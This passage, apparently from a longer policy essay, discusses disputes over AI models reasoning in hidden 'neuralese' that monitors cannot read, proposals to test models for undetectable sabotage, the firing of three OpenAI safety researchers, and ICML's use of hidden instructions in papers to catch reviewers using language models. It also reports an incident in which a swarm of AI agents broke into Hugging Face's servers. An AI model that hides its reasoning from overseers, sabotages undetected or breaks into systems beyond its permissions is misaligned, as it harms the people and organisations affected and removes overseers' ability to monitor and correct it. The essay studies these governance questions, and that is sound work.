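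The law has begun to support disclosure. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) reported that, under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers send the EU's AI Office a report covering what the 2025 paper requested. A company that must report to a regulator is less free to stay silent, though the regulator still depends largely on what the company finds.

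### Forbid the design or test the result?

OpenAI and Anthropic both treated the scoring errors as mistakes to correct. Stopping a practice is much harder when a company has chosen it to make a model better or cheaper.

On 1 September 2026, the technology news site *The Information* reported that the design of OpenAI's new model, Astra, let it do more of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers call reasoning in a form that people cannot read "neuralese". Hashim (2026) recounted in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* that Greenblatt said the news, if true, might be the worst single development for AI safety so far. Pachocki replied that Astra could compute at most about twice as far as GPT-4, a model from 2023, before having to write something down. Hashim took this to mean that Astra still had to write down much of its reasoning.

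Pachocki also said that OpenAI was committed to keeping its models' reasoning interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). But the company had acknowledged that its ability to monitor Astra had "decreased" compared with the previous model, according to Mint's *Caution*.

Constantin pointed out that Greenblatt and Pachocki had both signed the 2025 paper. The paper could not settle the dispute because it asked developers only to consider such designs and document their decisions, not to reject them. Some researchers now wanted a firmer rule but disagreed about what it should forbid.

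Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, proposed in *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* that companies use a model internally only if tests show that it cannot carry out sophisticated sabotage without getting caught. A company could choose how to meet this standard, whether by keeping the written reasoning informative or by finding a better way to examine the model. People who disagreed about the value of written reasoning could therefore support the same rule. Hubinger suggested starting with a joint statement or a call for legislation.

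A reply to the proposal argued for forbidding certain designs in advance:

- **Pressure after training.** By the time anyone can test a model, many people have worked hard on it and want to release it. They will dispute the test's methods, and they will do so again with every new model. Retraining the model would be extremely expensive, so the company will probably settle for a partial repair.
- **Gaps in the tests.** Tests look for a few kinds of misbehaviour that researchers already know about, while written reasoning can also reveal surprises.
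- **Late evidence.** A new design may do little harm at first and more with each generation, so clear evidence may arrive only when the company can no longer easily give the design up.

Hubinger answered that it is easier to persuade a company to drop a design once there is evidence of harm. The person who replied accepted this but doubted the evidence would come in time. Other participants disagreed about whether a ban could be precise enough to enforce. One thought the key terms were too vague for binding rules, and another believed that mathematics could define at least the most worrying designs exactly.

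The history of biologists' pauses is a reason to act early, since limits on recombinant DNA became harder to keep once people could profit from breaking them. People could apply a rule about designs by checking a fairly simple fact, as they can with the photograph on the Diamond Dealers Club's wall. But the fact would be a trade secret, and a ban might outlaw a design that later turns out to be safe. Hubinger's rule targets the danger more directly, but it needs a judge whom the companies trust, and they have not appointed one. Rivals who jointly gave up a cheaper design might also face the same antitrust problem as a joint slowdown.

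Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested regular reporting rather than a ban. Companies would report, for instance every six months, on how far their designs allow hidden reasoning. Outside experts would check the reports, if necessary by interviewing employees rather than inspecting the designs. The reports would cover both internal and released models that were at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. Each company would also publish its policy on trading performance against readable reasoning.

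Such reports could serve the companies much as the judge's register served medieval merchants. But no company had to accept the proposal, and checking the reports would depend on employees who felt free to talk to outsiders.

### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Balesni and Wang. All three had signed the 2025 paper before joining the company, and Korbak and Balesni were its lead authors.

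OpenAI fired three safety researchers and said an investigation had found a "breach of trust" and violations of clear policies on sensitive information. According to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company gave no further details publicly but insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers accused the company of putting its corporate interests before safety.

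Each of them reported a different explanation from the company. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of a July incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that he was fired for how he communicated with METR. He said that the company gave no details and that talking to METR was his job. Balesni said the company had told him that he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

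Wang said OpenAI had accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, and that she had opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the access itself was not the problem.

A *Wall Street Journal* investigation, which Hindustan Times ran as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, connects the dismissals to the dispute over hidden reasoning. Over the summer, Greenblatt drafted a proposal that companies avoid more opaque designs, and Balesni posted a link to it where Pachocki and about two dozen colleagues could see it. By August, Balesni and others at OpenAI had written a similar proposal, which he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He said OpenAI had authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt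 a version without company secrets.

After *The Information* published its story about Astra, OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its investigators suspected Greenblatt of passing on secrets, called in the three researchers and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some had set their messages to Greenblatt on the app Signal to disappear. Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI's leaders gave this as a reason for dismissing them. The spokeswoman said the company had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak.

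The public evidence does not show who is right. Any company might dismiss an employee who leaked a valuable design, but OpenAI has not said what information the three mishandled. The researchers' campaign for readable reasoning gave OpenAI a possible motive to remove them, but this does not prove that it dismissed them for that reason. An earlier case makes some outsiders suspicious. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak, and he replied that he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

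Whatever OpenAI's motive, employees who cannot tell which conversation led to Korbak losing his job may avoid all such conversations. Korbak told the *Wall Street Journal* that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise concerns. Detecting violations is the weakest part of the norm on model reasoning, and any such fear makes it harder because Redwood and METR learn much of what they know from employees.

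In a letter of 8 October, the three asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in outside safety auditors, preserve its ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. They also wanted clear rules on how employees may work with outside groups. A research leader at OpenAI told staff that the company "strongly agreed" with the recommendations. thezvi observed that OpenAI would have said this whether or not it meant it.

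OpenAI later acted on the first request by announcing agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other evaluators, which will study its models and safeguards from the inside, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But OpenAI said the work also supported its commitments under the White House accord, and it announced the agreements after California had sued it over 80 alleged incidents. The letter may have helped, but the government was putting much more pressure on OpenAI in the same direction.

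Outsiders also don't get enough access to check whether companies are following a rule about model designs. METR said OpenAI had redacted some of its findings from an earlier trial. Anthropic agreed in the autumn to give METR's staff access much like an employee's, but told its own employees not to share details of model designs, because of the risk of leaks. Outsiders can therefore study how a model behaves more easily than they can check whether a company is building the kind of model that Greenblatt and Balesni wanted to rule out.

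### Exit and voice

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that when an organisation gets worse, people can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. The threat of exit can give voice more force. But Hirschman warned that those who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which deprives the organisation of its best critics.

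OpenAI's experience in 2024 fits this warning. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* counted eight people known for their safety concerns who had recently left, including Aschenbrenner and another researcher the company had reportedly dismissed. Jan Leike, who had co-led the team preparing for superhuman AI, complained that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That week OpenAI said it was disbanding his team and spreading its work across the company.

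A much larger threat of exit had succeeded a few months earlier. When the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, 95% of the staff signed a letter demanding that the board resign and reinstate him, and warned that they might leave for Microsoft. He was back within days. OpenAI could replace eight researchers but not nearly all of its staff. The staff's power does not necessarily serve safety, however, since they used it to restore Altman, whom some of the safety researchers distrusted.

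People who leave can still speak out. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the eight, said he had given up his equity in OpenAI so that he could criticise it. He later signed the 2025 paper and was among the first to protest about Astra. Hirschman noticed that leaving an organisation does not always free people from its failures. Parents who move their child to a private school still live in a society that the public schools help shape. Similarly, a researcher who believes that AI endangers everyone is no safer after resigning.

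In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that AI could wipe out humanity. He said he did not want to take part in a race to build AI that improves itself, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data*. His warning spread widely, and within weeks the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed a slower pace, though this committed neither company to anything. Coxon was not the only reason for the change in mood, since METR had just published its alarming report on the Hugging Face incident. By early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also resigned and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary.

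Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, also signed the 2025 paper. On 8 October, the day the dismissed researchers published their letter, he called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. There is a good case for leaving. Safety researchers help make a company's products fit to sell, and their presence reassures customers and officials. They may also lose their jobs for the contacts with outsiders that would make their work useful to the public.

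One argument for staying is that insiders can do work that outsiders can't. People inside Anthropic and OpenAI found the scoring errors using data that no outsider had. If the most careful researchers leave, the company may replace them with people who look less carefully or are more willing to keep quiet. A single resignation may also do little to slow a company, while the person who resigns gives up a salary and perhaps shares. This is another free-rider problem, because everyone who wants a slower pace would benefit if enough people left together, but each would rather others went first.

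Events so far suggest that insiders have more influence over mistakes their employer wants to correct than over choices that give it an advantage. They got the errors found, measured and published. But Balesni's proposal to rule out opaque designs reached senior people at OpenAI and led to no known commitment. OpenAI did cancel the launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model in early October, citing safety concerns, but no public evidence shows whether its safety staff forced the decision.

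The choice is also less stark than Bengio's call makes it sound. A researcher who leaves for METR or Apollo may return to his old company's building as an evaluator. The company would no longer pay him, but he would still need its permission to enter.

### A gate that researchers control

AI researchers have much more power over one another when they run the institution that an offender needs. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) is one of the field's leading conferences, and a paper there can help a young researcher get a job. ICML relies on authors to review one another's submissions. For its 2026 meeting, it forbade some reviewers to use language models and allowed others limited use.

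To catch offenders, the organisers hid instructions in the files they sent to reviewers. A person reading the paper would not notice them, but a language model that received the file might follow them and put particular phrases into the review. In March 2026 the conference announced that it had caught about 500 reviewers who had used language models after agreeing not to. It rejected nearly 500 papers that these reviewers had submitted.

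The conference had several advantages over researchers who try to restrain an AI company. It had a written rule that each of these reviewers had accepted, organisers who could decide whether someone had broken it, and a test that did not depend on confession. It also lost little by punishing the offenders, because it had thousands of other papers to choose from. Like the medieval judge who heard complaints only from merchants who had consulted his register, the conference withheld something people wanted unless they did a duty they might otherwise have neglected.

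Rejecting a reviewer's paper also hurt co-authors who had not written the offending review, much as the count of Champagne's threatened ban would have hurt honest merchants from Piacenza. The test was easy to evade once people knew about it, so it probably missed careful offenders.

Conferences could use the same power to support the norm on model reasoning, for example by requiring authors who present a new model to state whether its training rewarded or penalised its written reasoning. Young researchers would probably comply, as biologists do when a journal asks about their precautions. But a frontier developer can announce its most important models on its own website, and its customers do not ask whether a conference has accepted the paper.
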